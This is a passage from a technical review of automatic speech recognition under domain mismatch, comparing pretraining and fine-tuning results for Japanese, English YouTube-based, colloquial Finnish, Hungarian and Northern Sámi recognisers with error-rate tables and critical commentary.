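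For speech recognition, AIST fine-tuned the large Kushinada model on transcribed television and the Corpus of Spontaneous Japanese. With a language model, it had a CER of 10.9% on TEDx talks, according to the model card from imprt. Ashihara and colleagues had reached 12.6% on the same test set with a model pretrained on about 2,500 hours of talks and television, and 13.1% without pretraining. They used neither a language model nor transcripts from the Corpus of Spontaneous Japanese for that test, so the extra hours of television may explain only part of Kushinada's lead. The test also covers only prepared speeches to an audience.

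Despite its name, the Corpus of Spontaneous Japanese also consists mainly of people giving talks. Pretraining on television does help on this corpus when the alternative is English. *Release of Pre-Trained Models for the Japanese Language* (2024) describes a HuBERT model from the company rinna, pretrained on 19,000 hours of Japanese television. After fine-tuning on 32 hours of the corpus, it had WERs of 9.30%, 7.07% and 6.87% on the three test sets, compared with 13.12%, 10.33% and 10.66% for a HuBERT model pretrained on English audiobooks. With 552 hours of transcripts, its WERs were still 21% to 27% lower than the English model's. However, the two models' pretraining data differed in language, genre and quantity.

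Ashihara and colleagues compared two models pretrained on Japanese speech. The one pretrained on the corpus alone had CERs of 4.6%, 3.2% and 3.7% on the same three test sets. Adding 2,031 hours of television to the pretraining audio lowered the first CER to 4.5% and left the other two unchanged. They fine-tuned both models on all 516 hours of the corpus, which left little room for improvement.

Real conversation is much harder to recognise. Fukayama also reports results for a HuBERT model in a separate experiment, without identifying it as Kushinada. Its CER was between 3.9% and 5.1% on the Corpus of Spontaneous Japanese, but 34.7% on the dialect conversations of COJADS. Dialect, noise, overlapping speakers and short utterances could all contribute to the difference. Matsuzaki and colleagues isolated the effect of utterance length by training small recognisers from scratch on 15,000 COJADS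 utterances. When they selected longer utterances for training and testing, averaging 4.1 seconds instead of 1.8, the median CER fell from 73.2% to 61.7%.

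## Online video: Google's studies of training sets built on YouTube

YouTube holds far more speech than any one broadcast archive, and its content includes lectures, news and interviews. Google's training sets drawn from it grew from about 117,000 hours in 2018 to 12 million in 2023. The recognisers are now old, but the experiments tested, on a scale few others can match, whether enough varied speech makes up for a speaking style missing from the training data.

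### Search, call centres and video in 2018

In *Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training*, Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018) trained one recogniser on about 34,000 hours of voice search and dictation, one on 1,000 hours of call-centre speech and one on 117,000 hours of YouTube. They trained a fourth on all of these plus some other Google recordings, 162,000 hours in total. All four used supervised training from the start. The tests included telephone conversations, which none of the training sets contained.

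| Test speech | WER, trained on search and dictation | WER, trained on call centres | WER, trained on YouTube | WER, trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 10.5% | 98.6% | 16.3% | 10.2% |
| Dictation | 7.7% | 97.8% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| Dictation, reduced to 8 kHz sampling | 8.2% | 24.1% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Call centres | 25.4% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| YouTube | 54.9% | 97.2% | 15.9% | 16.3% |
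| Telephone conversations (unseen) | 31.4% | 27.8% | 24.2% | 20.9% |

Of the three specialised recognisers, the one trained on YouTube transferred best. It matched the call-centre recogniser on call-centre speech and made the fewest errors on the unseen telephone conversations. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of sources within YouTube. That is plausible, but the YouTube set was also by far the largest, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

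Acoustic similarity mattered less. The researchers compared 50 recordings from each domain using i-vectors, compact summaries of how a recording sounds. Call-centre speech was closest to the telephone conversations and YouTube was second, but the call-centre recogniser did worse on those conversations than the YouTube recogniser, probably because it had so little training data.

The YouTube recogniser did poorly on telephone speech. Its WER was 24.2%, against 13.5% for a recogniser trained from scratch on only 700 hours of telephone conversations, though YouTube supplied 167 times as much audio. The narrow frequency range of telephone recordings doesn't explain the gap, because Narayanan and colleagues reduced a random half of the training utterances to 8 kHz sampling, and the YouTube recogniser had the same WER on dictation at either sampling rate. The language model came partly from search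 queries and dictated text, which suit conversation badly, but both recognisers used it, so it doesn't explain the gap either. The remaining explanations are the conversational style itself and other distortions on telephone lines.

Fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed telephone speech removed most of the gap. It lowered the WER of the recogniser trained on everything from 20.9% to 13.2%, slightly better than training from scratch on 700 hours. Fine-tuning on all 700 hours lowered it to 10.1%. The search and dictation recogniser reached only 16.3% after fine-tuning on the same ten hours. Broad training data therefore helped with the new domain, mainly by making fine-tuning on a small sample more effective.

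The call-centre column also bears on the collapse of the 2021 recogniser trained only on telephone speech in both stages. Narayanan and colleagues' call-centre recogniser, trained only on 8 kHz recordings, had a WER of 97.8% on the dictation test. When they removed the higher frequencies from the test recordings, its WER fell to 24.1%. This was a different kind of model, but the result is strong evidence that unfamiliar frequencies alone can cause such a collapse.

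### From a million hours to 12 million

In *BigSSL*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2021) at Google used wav2vec 2.0 to pretrain a one-billion-parameter model on about 900,000 hours of YouTube audio. They fine-tuned it on SpeechStew, a mixture of seven transcribed English collections, and compared it with an earlier model of the same size pretrained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks.

| Test speech | WER, pretrained on audiobooks | WER, pretrained on YouTube |
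|---|---|---|
| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI) | 22.7% | 17.7% |
| Meetings, headset microphones (AMI) | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Calls between family members (CallHome) | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| Calls between strangers (Switchboard) | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Talks (TED-LIUM) | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Audiobooks, harder set (LibriSpeech) | 3.3% | 3.5% |

Pretraining on YouTube audio helped most with meetings, especially when the microphone was far from the speakers. It helped much less with telephone calls, perhaps partly because the fine-tuning data already contained far more transcribed calls than meetings, leaving less for pretraining to improve. On audiobooks, pretraining on YouTube was slightly worse than pretraining on audiobooks, even with 15 times as much audio.

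Results were less favourable on British English telephone speech. Zhang and colleagues pretrained a 600-million-parameter model on YouTube, then trained it on another 500,000 hours of YouTube with machine-generated transcripts. Its WER on the telephone test was 27.2%, which fell to 21.2% after fine-tuning on 320 hours of telephone speech and 30 hours of video. A much smaller recogniser, which had no self-supervised pretraining and could not use later audio to interpret earlier sounds, reached 22.5% after fine-tuning on the telephone speech alone. Once both models had telephone transcripts, the YouTube data gave the larger one an advantage of only 1.3 percentage points.

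*Google USM*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023), describes a two-billion-parameter model pretrained on 12 million hours of YouTube audio in more than 300 languages. After fine-tuning only on YouTube speech, the model had a WER of 10.5% or 10.8% on the SpeechStew tests, depending on the decoder. Fine-tuning on SpeechStew's own transcripts instead gave 7.4%. Part of this difference may come from spelling and transcription conventions, which also vary between collections.

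The YouTube recognisers did well on some unfamiliar speech. On CORAAL, a collection of long recordings of African American English, they had WERs of 11.2% and 12.1%, compared with 13.2% at best for the supervised recogniser Whisper. None of the CORAAL recordings were available for training, so varied video evidently covered much of what this test required. The telephone results show that this coverage is uneven and that adding more hours of video does not necessarily fill a particular gap.

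### Transcribing the target speech by machine

Another way to fill a gap is to collect speech from the target domain and transcribe it with a recogniser. Hwang, Misra and colleagues combined this with self-supervised pretraining in *Large-scale ASR Domain Adaptation using Self- and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021). Their source data was 374,000 hours of transcribed speech, including 226,000 hours of YouTube and 27,000 hours of voice commands averaging 4.6 seconds. The target was 26,000 hours of what they call natural conversation, in utterances averaging 10.4 seconds.

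They first pretrained the part of the model that processes audio on all 400,000 hours, without transcripts. They then trained a "teacher" recogniser on the source transcripts and 3% of the target transcripts, about 800 hours. The teacher transcribed the other 97% of the target speech and estimated its confidence in each word. The researchers discarded the 24% of these utterances whose average confidence was below 0.9. Finally, they trained the pretrained "student" on the human transcripts and the remaining machine transcripts. They artificially distorted the student's audio but not the teacher's, so the student had to produce the same words from poorer recordings.

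| Target transcripts by people | Self-supervised pretraining | Machine-made transcripts | WER, target conversation | WER, voice commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| None | Yes | No | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| None | No | Yes | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| 3% | No | No | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| 3% | Yes | No | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| 3% | No | Yes | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| 3% | Yes | Yes | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 100% | No | No | 3.2% | 6.0% |

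With 3% of the target transcripts, the combined method did slightly better than ordinary supervised training on all of them. But most of the recovery came from the 800 hours alone, which lowered the WER from 6.2% to 3.7%. The 13.5% improvement in the abstract is the further relative drop from 3.7% to 3.2%.

Machine-made transcripts were more effective than pretraining, closing 93% of the gap between 6.2% and 3.2% without human transcripts from the target domain, compared with 57% for pretraining. Hwang and colleagues conclude that pretraining improves the model in general and that machine-made transcripts close the gap between domains. The small improvement on voice commands after pretraining fits this view. However, the researchers did not pretrain a model on the source audio alone, so the 57% may include benefits unrelated to the target domain.

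The method works only if the teacher can already transcribe the target speech reasonably well. Here it could, since a recogniser trained without any target transcripts had a word error rate of only 6.2%, and the source data included some telephone speech. In Zhu and colleagues' telephone experiment, machine-made transcripts helped even though the starting recogniser was much weaker. Both projects also had plenty of target audio, so a developer with only a few hours of recordings could not do the same.

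### Ask2mask: choosing what to hide by confidence

Confidence scores can also guide pretraining. wav2vec 2.0 hides randomly chosen stretches of speech and gives every utterance equal weight, even if it is mostly noise. In *Ask2Mask*, Baskar, Rosenberg and colleagues (2022) instead used confidence scores from a separate recogniser, the scorer, to choose which stretches to hide and how much weight to give each utterance. They pretrained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks rather than on YouTube.

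The scorer is a CTC recogniser trained on 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks. For each frame of the untranscribed audio, it gives a probability to every possible label, and the highest of these is the frame's confidence, $s_t$. A frame where one label has a probability of 0.9 therefore scores higher than one where the best label has only 0.3. The procedure then draws the starting points of the hidden stretches one at a time. The probability that the next stretch starts at frame $t$ is

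$$p(t) = \frac{s_t}{\sum_{v \in R} s_v}$$

where $R$ is the set of frames not yet drawn as starting points. The frame with confidence 0.9 is three times as likely to be drawn as the one with 0.3. Since the model's loss depends only on the hidden frames, it spends more of its training on predicting speech that the scorer could identify clearly.

An optional second step multiplies each utterance's loss by its average confidence over all frames, so an utterance with an average of 0.8 counts twice as much as one with 0.4.

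Baskar and colleagues tested this with w2v-BERT, which combines wav2vec 2.0's training task with a task like HuBERT's. The table gives results for a 600-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech for the first row and on SpeechStew for the others. Neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning data included the dinner party recordings, which come from the CHiME-6 collection.

| Test speech | Random masking | Ask2mask | Ask2mask with weighted utterances |
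|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, harder set | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Talks | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Read sentences (Common Voice) | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 9.2% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 21.5% | 21.0% | 20.7% |
| Dinner parties | 55.5% | 54.3% | 53.9% |

The method made no difference on audiobooks, which matched the pretraining audio, and lowered the WER on the other sets by a relative 2% to 4.5%. The abstract's figure of 11.6% comes from a comparison with an earlier supervised system.

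The effect was clearer in a smaller model fine-tuned on meetings. With the distant microphone, its WER fell from 31.6% with random masking to 27.3% with ask2mask. Masking the frames with the lowest confidence instead raised WER to 37.8%, so the choice of frames evidently matters. Weighting the utterances without changing the masking lowered WER to 28.2%, which was most of the improvement.

However, a scorer can be highly confident about speech that is unlike the target. All the pretraining audio was read speech, so ask2mask could pick out clearer reading but could not add any conversation. In a mixed collection such as YouTube, a scorer trained on audiobooks might even give casual speech low scores and steer the model away from it. Baskar and colleagues left mixed pretraining data to future work. Their scorer trained on meetings lowered the WER on distant-microphone meetings only slightly,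 to 27.0%, but raised it on the harder audiobook set from 8.9% to 9.7%.

### Selecting speech by closeness to a target

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Data Selection via Discrete Speech Representation for ASR*, selected YouTube audio by how much it resembled the target. They converted each utterance into a sequence of discrete sound codes, $q$, like those that wav2vec 2.0's quantiser produces. They then trained two small language models on such codes, one on target speech and one on general YouTube speech, and scored each utterance by

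$$\frac{\log P_T(q) - \log P_G(q)}{\mathrm{length}(q)}$$

$P_T$ and $P_G$ are the probabilities that the target and general models assign to the sequence. A high score means the sounds are more typical of the target than of YouTube as a whole. The method needs no transcripts. With LibriSpeech as the target, the researchers kept the 60,000 highest-scoring hours out of a million for pretraining.

| Pretraining audio | Hours | WER, fine-tuned on 960 hours | WER, fine-tuned on 100 hours |
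|---|---|---|---|
| All YouTube audio | 1,000,000 | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| YouTube, closest to LibriSpeech | 60,000 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Audiobooks | 60,000 | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Closest YouTube and audiobooks | 120,000 | 2.8% | 4.4% |

On the harder LibriSpeech test set, a well-chosen 6% of the audio gave a lower word error rate (WER) than all of it. In shorter pretraining runs, 60,000 random hours gave a WER of 4.1%, barely worse than the 3.9% from the full million, so most of the million hours added very little for this target. Selecting audio by a recogniser's confidence gave 3.5%, and selecting it by closeness to the target gave 3.3%.

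But every pretraining experiment targeted audiobooks. The only evidence on conversation comes from a supervised experiment, in which Lu and colleagues added transcribed speech to the 40 hours of dinner-party recordings in CHiME-6. Adding 800 random hours from a varied public collection gave a WER of 51.2%, adding 800 hours chosen for closeness to the target gave 48.0%, and adding the whole collection gave 47.9%. So selection can work for conversation too, at least when the collection contains speech similar enough to the target.

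Recent studies of how closely training data matches the target have also used supervised recognisers. In *Which Data Matter?*, Aldeneh, Seto and colleagues (2026) at Apple started with 102,000 hours of YouTube-derived English with machine-made transcripts. For each target, they selected 5% of the data, favouring utterances that resembled the target in voice, pronunciation and meaning but did not duplicate one another. When a recogniser with 107 million parameters was trained on these subsets rather than all the data, its WER fell from 14.3% to 10.7% on the harder LibriSpeech set, from 25.4% to 23.6% on Common Voice, and from 6.5% to 5.9% on talks.

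Training on the selected speech gave better results on talks than training on TED-LIUM's own training set (7.8%), but it did not beat LibriSpeech's training set on audiobooks (8.0%). Choosing one subset for all three targets, none of which was casual conversation, usually worked less well than choosing a separate subset for each. This suggests that a single selection cannot serve every style equally.

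Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, tested on something closer to spontaneous speech, monologues recorded in Japanese cafés, museums and streets. They trained a recogniser on 90,000 hours of captioned speech from the internet, then fine-tuned it on the 500,000 clips that sounded most like the target. This gave a character error rate of 35.3%, compared with 36.7% for randomly chosen clips. The test collection has no training set, so the researchers presumably used the test recordings, without transcripts, to choose the clips.

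Matsuura and Mimura also found that filtering too strictly worsened results. Before selecting clips, they discarded those where the recogniser's output differed too much from the captions. Allowing differences of up to 30% gave the best result. When they kept only perfect matches, fine-tuning on even the most similar clips gave a CER of 37.9%, worse than no fine-tuning. They suggest that a strict filter discards correctly captioned speech that is hard to recognise.

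## Colloquial Finnish: moving a model from formal to everyday speech

Selecting audio by style works only if the collection contains enough of that style, and for a long time researchers had very little everyday Finnish. Moisio, Porjazovski and colleagues (2022), in *Lahjoita puhetta*, counted about 40 hours of transcribed spontaneous speech, against more than 3,000 hours from the Finnish parliament, where speakers often read from notes. A public campaign then collected thousands of hours of casual speech. A group at Aalto University has used these recordings to test whether continued pretraining can move a model from formal to everyday Finnish.

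### Words without a fixed spelling

Finnish spelling follows pronunciation closely, so a casual pronunciation usually has its own written form. "I am" is "minä olen" in formal Finnish but often "mä oon" in conversation, and some dialects have "mie" or "mää" for "I". Speakers also run words together and use nonstandard inflections and words that rarely appear in print. Sounds tend to be shorter than in read speech. A recogniser trained only on parliamentary speech therefore encounters unfamiliar spellings and sounds. If it outputs "minä olen" where the reference has "mä oon", the meaning is right but this counts as two word errors.

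The new recordings form the Donate Speech corpus (Lahjoita puhetta in Finnish). The national broadcaster, Yle, advertised the campaign on radio and television in 2020 and 2021, and people recorded themselves on a website or phone app in response to a question, picture or video. More than 20,000 people from every region donated about 3,600 hours of speech, about 1,600 of which have transcripts. The median recording lasts about 40 seconds. Women donated over three times as much speech as men. The speech is spontaneous, but most of it is one person talking to a device, so it has little of the interruption and overlap of real conversation.

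Even careful transcribers disagree about how to write down colloquial Finnish. When Moisio and colleagues had four companies transcribe the same hour of speech, the WER of one transcript against another was between 13.6% and 20.5%. Without the company that differed most from the others, the WER was between 13.6% and 16.0% and the CER between 4.7% and 5.4%. A recogniser can learn the transcribers' habits, so these figures are not a strict lower limit on its error rate, but if its WER on this corpus is around 15%, many of the errors may be only differences in spelling.

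### Continued pretraining on donated speech

Getman, Grósz and Kurimo (2024), in *What happens in continued pre-training?*, compared several ways to specialise wav2vec 2.0 for colloquial Finnish. One was to fine-tune a model pretrained on European Parliament speech. The large version was pretrained on 42,500 hours in three related languages (17,700 in Hungarian, 14,200 in Finnish and 10,600 in Estonian), and the base version on the Finnish part alone. Another was to pretrain a model from scratch on Donate Speech, which has about 3,200 hours of usable training audio. A third, continued pretraining, trained the parliament model further on Donate Speech.

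They fine-tuned each model on either 100 or 1,500 hours of transcribed donated speech. The Hugging Face page for one of the finished recognisers, *Colloquial Finnish Wav2vec2-Large ASR*, lists the WERs on the corpus's development and test sets. Each set has about ten hours of speech from 103 people who do not appear in the training data.

| Model and pretraining | 100 hours, development set | 100 hours, test set | 1,500 hours, development set | 1,500 hours, test set |
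|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, parliament | 21.0% | 23.0% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Large, donated speech from scratch | 21.7% | 23.9% | 17.5% | 19.3% |
| Large, parliament then donated speech | 20.2% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 18.0% |
| Base, parliament | 29.4% | 31.9% | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Base, donated speech from scratch | 26.4% | 28.9% | 21.6% | 24.4% |
| Base, parliament then donated speech | 22.5% | 25.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |

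Continued pretraining gave the lowest WER in every column, but its advantage varied a lot. For the large model, it improved on the parliament model's test-set WER by only 0.2 points with 100 hours of transcripts, but by 2.5 points (12% relative) with 1,500 hours.

The base model benefited much more. With continued pretraining on untranscribed casual speech and 100 hours of transcripts, it did almost as well as the base parliament model did with 1,500 hours of transcripts. Given 1,500 hours, the base model with continued pretraining beat the large parliament model, which has more than three times as many parameters.

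*Self-supervised learning for colloquial Finnish*, a master's thesis from the same university, found a smaller benefit with base models. Continued pretraining of a Finnish model reached a WER of 28.1%, only slightly better than pretraining from scratch.

### Why the order changes with more transcripts

Among the large models, the one pretrained on parliamentary speech beat the one pretrained from scratch on casual speech when both had 100 hours of transcripts, but did worse when both had 1,500 hours. The likeliest reason is that the from-scratch model had only 3,200 hours of pretraining audio, which is little for 317 million parameters. With few transcripts, a recogniser has to rely on its pretraining, and the parliament model was pretrained on about 13 times as much speech. More transcripts could make up for the from-scratch model's shortage of pretraining audio, while its pretraining on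 casual speech remained useful. Its WER on the development set fell by 4.1 points between 100 and 1,500 hours, compared with 1.9 for the parliament model.

The base models fit the first half of this explanation. A smaller model needs less audio, and the base model trained from scratch was already three points ahead with 100 hours. In English, Berrebbi and colleagues also found that a large model did worse than a base model when both were pretrained on only about 108 hours of audio.

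The second half fits less well, because if familiarity with casual speech had remained as valuable with more transcripts, the base model trained from scratch should have kept its lead, but the two base models finished level on the test set. It is unclear why the large parliament model gained so little from the extra transcripts. The frozen convolutional layers may have limited it, though they should have held back the base model too. An unlucky fine-tuning run is also possible, since there is only one result per setting.

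### Codewords before and after

To see what had changed inside the models, Getman and colleagues also examined the codewords, the entries to which wav2vec 2.0's quantiser rounds each frame. Pretraining does not specify what the codewords should represent. The pretraining task rewards the model for distinguishing speech sounds if frames of the same sound tend to receive the same codewords, but it is less useful for recognition if the codewords group frames by something else, such as background noise.

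In their analysis, continued pretraining improved these groups of codewords. This suggests that the model learned something about how colloquial Finnish sounds, rather than only adjusting its Transformer to an unchanged set of targets. The result is weaker evidence that it learned words or spelling, because the donated speech had no transcripts at this stage. The recogniser still has to learn spellings such as "mä oon" from its fine-tuning data or an external language model.

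Codewords partly reflect speaking style. Mihajlik, Kádár and colleagues (2023), in *What kind of multi- or cross-lingual pre-training is the most effective*, counted how often each codeword of the same three-language parliament model occurred in the speech of Hungarian speakers. The averages for interviews, discussions and other spontaneous speech were clearly separate from those for read and repeated sentences, though individual speakers overlapped a good deal. A model pretrained on parliamentary speech thus already responds differently to the two styles, and continued pretraining can build on that.

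However, developers discard the quantiser before fine-tuning, so better codewords can improve a transcript only indirectly, by giving the rest of the network better targets to learn from. A stronger test would continue pretraining with the old codewords held fixed and measure how much of the reduction in WER disappeared.

### 158,000 hours, mostly talk radio

After its work on casual speech, the group pretrained Finnish wav2vec 2.0 models on a much larger collection of more than 150,000 hours (Getman, Grósz and colleagues, 2025, *Is your model big enough?*). About 138,000 of these hours came from the national radio and television archive, according to the model card *Finnish Wav2vec2-Large*. A single talk-radio station, YlePuhe, supplied 60% of the total and Donate Speech less than 2%. The card includes a warning about a possible bias towards the voices of radio and television hosts.

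Speech-detection software did most of the data cleaning, as it had in the failed attempt to pretrain on Dutch television. Pretraining worked this time, perhaps because talk radio contains less music than television. Getman and colleagues report better generalisation than earlier models and good results from little transcribed speech, with WERs up to 14 points lower.

For colloquial Finnish, all this audio was not clearly better than a small amount of the right kind. In *Finnish Wav2vec2-Base ASR*, Getman and Grosz report a WER of 22.3% on the Donate Speech test set for the base version, fine-tuned on 1,500 hours of donated speech and 3,100 hours from the Finnish parliament. The 2024 base model with continued pretraining reached 19.7% with only the 1,500 hours. The comparison is not exact, because the added parliament transcripts may have hurt a model of this size. The large version did benefit,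 with a WER of 16.9% against 18.0%.

A follow-up shows what happened when the group used three times as much audio. Getman, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026), in *From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL*, began with everything in the archive from 26 television channels, 85 radio stations and online media. Speech detection reduced 2.1 million hours to 1.2 million, and removing repeated material such as advertisements and reruns left 890,000. They then kept only segments that an existing Finnish recogniser could transcribe with confidence, which they defined as

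$$C = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} \log P(\hat{y}_t \mid X)$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the most probable symbol at frame $t$ of the audio $X$, and $S$ is the set of frames where that symbol is not a blank. They required $C$ to be at least −0.1, which means a typical probability of about 90% per letter. This left 471,000 hours. In tests with base models, filtering by confidence lowered the WER by a relative 3% to 7% compared with filtering by language.

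The table compares models with the same architecture pretrained on the 2025 and 2026 collections. All were fine-tuned on the same 4,600 hours, so only the donated speech matches the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Pretraining audio | Donated speech | Common Voice (read) | FLEURS (read) | Radio broadcasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 95 million parameters | 158,000 h | 22.3% | 10.6% | 13.3% | 27.5% |
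| Base | 471,000 h | 22.3% | 9.7% | 13.0% | 24.9% |
| Large, 317 million | 158,000 h | 16.9% | 5.9% | 10.7% | 23.6% |
| Large | 471,000 h | 16.8% | 6.2% | 10.4% | 21.0% |
| X-Large, 965 million | 158,000 h | 16.4% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 22.4% |
| X-Large | 471,000 h | 16.3% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 19.5% |

Tripling the amount of audio made almost no difference on donated speech at any model size. For the two larger models, this may be because their error rates are close to the rate at which transcribers disagree. That cannot explain the base model's result, because replacing its Transformer layers with Conformer layers, which add convolutions, lowered its WER from 22.3% to 18.9% with the same 471,000 hours of audio.

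The most consistent improvement was on radio, at a relative 9% to 13%. The radio test consists of two one-hour broadcasts. Getman and colleagues' label for it, "out-of-domain", applies only to fine-tuning, because the new pretraining audio covered many more radio stations than the old. The other unseen tests are read sentences, so none of them tests how the models handle an unfamiliar kind of conversation.

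### The Layer Utilization Rate

Developers often cannot measure WER in a new domain because they have no transcribed speech from it. The 2025 study proposes the Layer Utilization Rate, the percentage of neurons in each layer that contribute strongly to the recogniser's output. This rate is meant to indicate whether a fine-tuned model's size and architecture suit it to unseen domains.

The calculation needs a measure of how much each neuron contributes. In their work on Sámi, Getman, Grósz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards large-scale speech foundation models for a low-resource minority language*, obtained one with a method called integrated gradients, and the Layer Utilization Rate probably rests on a similar procedure. The method starts from a baseline, often with every neuron in the layer set to zero, and moves in small steps to the neurons' actual values. At each step, it measures how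 sensitive the output is to each neuron. For neuron $i$, the contribution (called its attribution) is

$$a_i = (h_i - h'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(h' + \alpha (h - h')\big)}{\partial h_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $h$ holds the layer's actual values, $h'$ the baseline values, and $y$ is the score of the character that the recogniser chose. The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual values. The Sámi study added up the attributions over the recordings and counted a neuron as highly contributing if its total was more than one standard deviation from the layer's mean. With that threshold, the rate for layer $\ell$ would be

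$$\mathrm{LUR}_\ell = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of neurons with } |a_i - \mu_\ell| > \sigma_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the attributions and $n_\ell$ is the number of neurons. If 102 of a layer's 1,024 neurons pass the threshold, the rate is about 10%. Because the method uses the recogniser's own output, it needs audio but no transcripts.

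This kind of threshold measures how contributions are distributed within a layer. Doubling every attribution would also double the standard deviation, so the rate would stay the same. A low rate means a few neurons have much larger attributions than the rest. This could be a sign that the layer has spare capacity, or that it has learned compact and useful features.

Research on other kinds of networks makes a link between network use and generalisation plausible. *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance* (2022) found that use of the final layers predicted how well small image classifiers generalised, and that these layers stored much of what did not carry over to new images. *Model Utility Law* (2025) found that more capable language models tended to activate a smaller share of their neurons for a task. Both studies define use differently from the Finnish study, so they support the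 general idea more than its particular measure.

Getman and colleagues conclude that the rate can indicate a model's potential on unseen domains. But their 2025 models came in three sizes, and the larger models always did better on both familiar and unfamiliar speech, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily with size would correlate with generalisation. To be useful, the rate would have to predict which of two models does better on unfamiliar speech when both are the same size and perform similarly on familiar test sets.

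The 2026 results show how hard that could be. Of two Conformer models of the same size, the one with 36 layers had a lower WER than the one with 24 layers on Common Voice (4.3% against 4.5%) but a higher WER on radio (21.0% against 19.9%). A rate calculated once on familiar speech could not predict both results. A rate calculated on untranscribed audio from each new domain might, and a convincing test would calculate it for many models and domains before anyone measured the WERs. Until such a test is done, a developer would learn more by transcribing an hour or two of the new speech.

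### Hungarian speakers in two styles

The Finnish experiments changed the pretraining audio but did not compare casual and read speech from the same people. Mihajlik and colleagues made that comparison with BEA-Base, a Hungarian corpus in which every speaker talks spontaneously and also reads or repeats sentences under the same recording conditions. They fine-tuned various pretrained models on 71 hours of speech from 114 speakers and tested them on 16 others. The table gives results without an external language model.

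| Pretrained model | Pretraining audio | WER, spontaneous | WER, read or repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uralic wav2vec 2.0 | 42,500 h, 3 languages | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| XLS-R | 440,000 h, 128 languages | 15.6% | 6.2% |
| XLSR-53 | 56,000 h, 53 languages | 16.6% | 5.8% |
| Conformer (supervised) | English | 17.2% | 5.2% |
| Whisper large-v2 (supervised) | Multilingual | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| MMS | 491,000 h, 1,406 languages | 18.8% | 6.7% |
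| English wav2vec 2.0 | 60,000 h, audiobooks | 19.2% | 8.5% |

The three-language parliament model, which Getman and colleagues had used as their large starting point, came first in both styles. The order of the other models depended on the style. Whisper was almost as good as the winner on read speech but fifth on spontaneous speech. It may have been at a disadvantage because its encoder stayed frozen during fine-tuning, while the wav2vec 2.0 encoders could adapt. XLS-R beat XLSR-53 on spontaneous speech but lost to it on read speech. A developer who ranked these models by their results on read speech would have found the best one for spontaneous speech, but could easily have picked a poor second choice.

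Mihajlik and colleagues attribute the Uralic model's success to the high proportion of Hungarian in its pretraining data and of speech close to spontaneous, such as parliamentary debate. The evidence is stronger for language than for style. XLS-R and MMS were also pretrained on Hungarian parliament speech, but it made up a much smaller share of their audio. If style were the main reason, the Uralic model's lead should have been larger on spontaneous speech. Its WER was 26% lower than XLS-R's on spontaneous speech and 31% lower on read speech. Against XLSR-53, the figures were 31% and 27%, so the results show no consistent extra benefit for spontaneous speech. Pretraining on the target language, even in a different style, may also help explain why the parliament model was so hard to beat in Finnish with only 100 hours of transcripts.

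The best model still made 2.7 times as many errors per word on spontaneous speech as on read speech, even though the speakers and recording conditions were the same and the fine-tuning data contained plenty of spontaneous speech. Adding a language model widened the gap in relative terms. Mihajlik and colleagues trained one on transcripts of spoken Hungarian and adapted it to BEA-Base. It cut the WER by 43% on read speech, to 2.4%, but by only 9% on spontaneous speech, to 10.5%.

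## Northern Sámi: a recogniser that writes the words it was trained on

In a 2025 study of Northern Sámi, a language with about 20,000 speakers, Getman and colleagues examined the wrong words that recognisers write, which a word error rate does not show. Their best recogniser kept replacing two short words with a third that was common in its fine-tuning transcripts. This is the clearest published example of vocabulary-level over-tuning, in which a fine-tuned recogniser writes familiar words where the audio contains others.

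### From radio to parliament to other speech

The pretraining audio came from 35,614 hours of broadcasts by Yle Saamen Radio, the Sámi service of Finland's national broadcaster. Speech-detection software removed the 37% that it classed as music, silence or other non-speech, leaving 22,415 hours. For fine-tuning, the researchers used about 20 hours of transcribed speech from the Sámi Parliament in Norway. They tested on one hour of other recordings, some read aloud and some spontaneous, with varying sound quality. The pretraining, fine-tuning and test speech therefore all came from different domains.

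Parliamentary transcripts contain a limited range of everyday words. An earlier recogniser was fine-tuned on 20 hours of Sámi Parliament speech. In its model card, *Northern Sámi Wav2vec2-Large ASR*, GetmanY1 warns of a possible bias towards formal Sámi.

The researchers pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models in two sizes. They trained some from scratch on the radio broadcasts alone. For the others, they took European Parliament models like those in the colloquial Finnish experiments, pretrained only on languages related to Sámi, and continued pretraining them on the broadcasts. The table gives results on the one-hour test set, with greedy decoding for the four new models.

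| Recogniser | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, earlier system | 47.70% | 15.15% |
| Whisper (supervised) | 43.15% | 14.05% |
| Base, radio from scratch | 43.07% | 16.50% |
| Base, parliament then radio | 43.04% | 15.76% |
| Large, radio from scratch | 33.32% | 12.76% |
| Large, parliament then radio | 32.28% | 10.83% |

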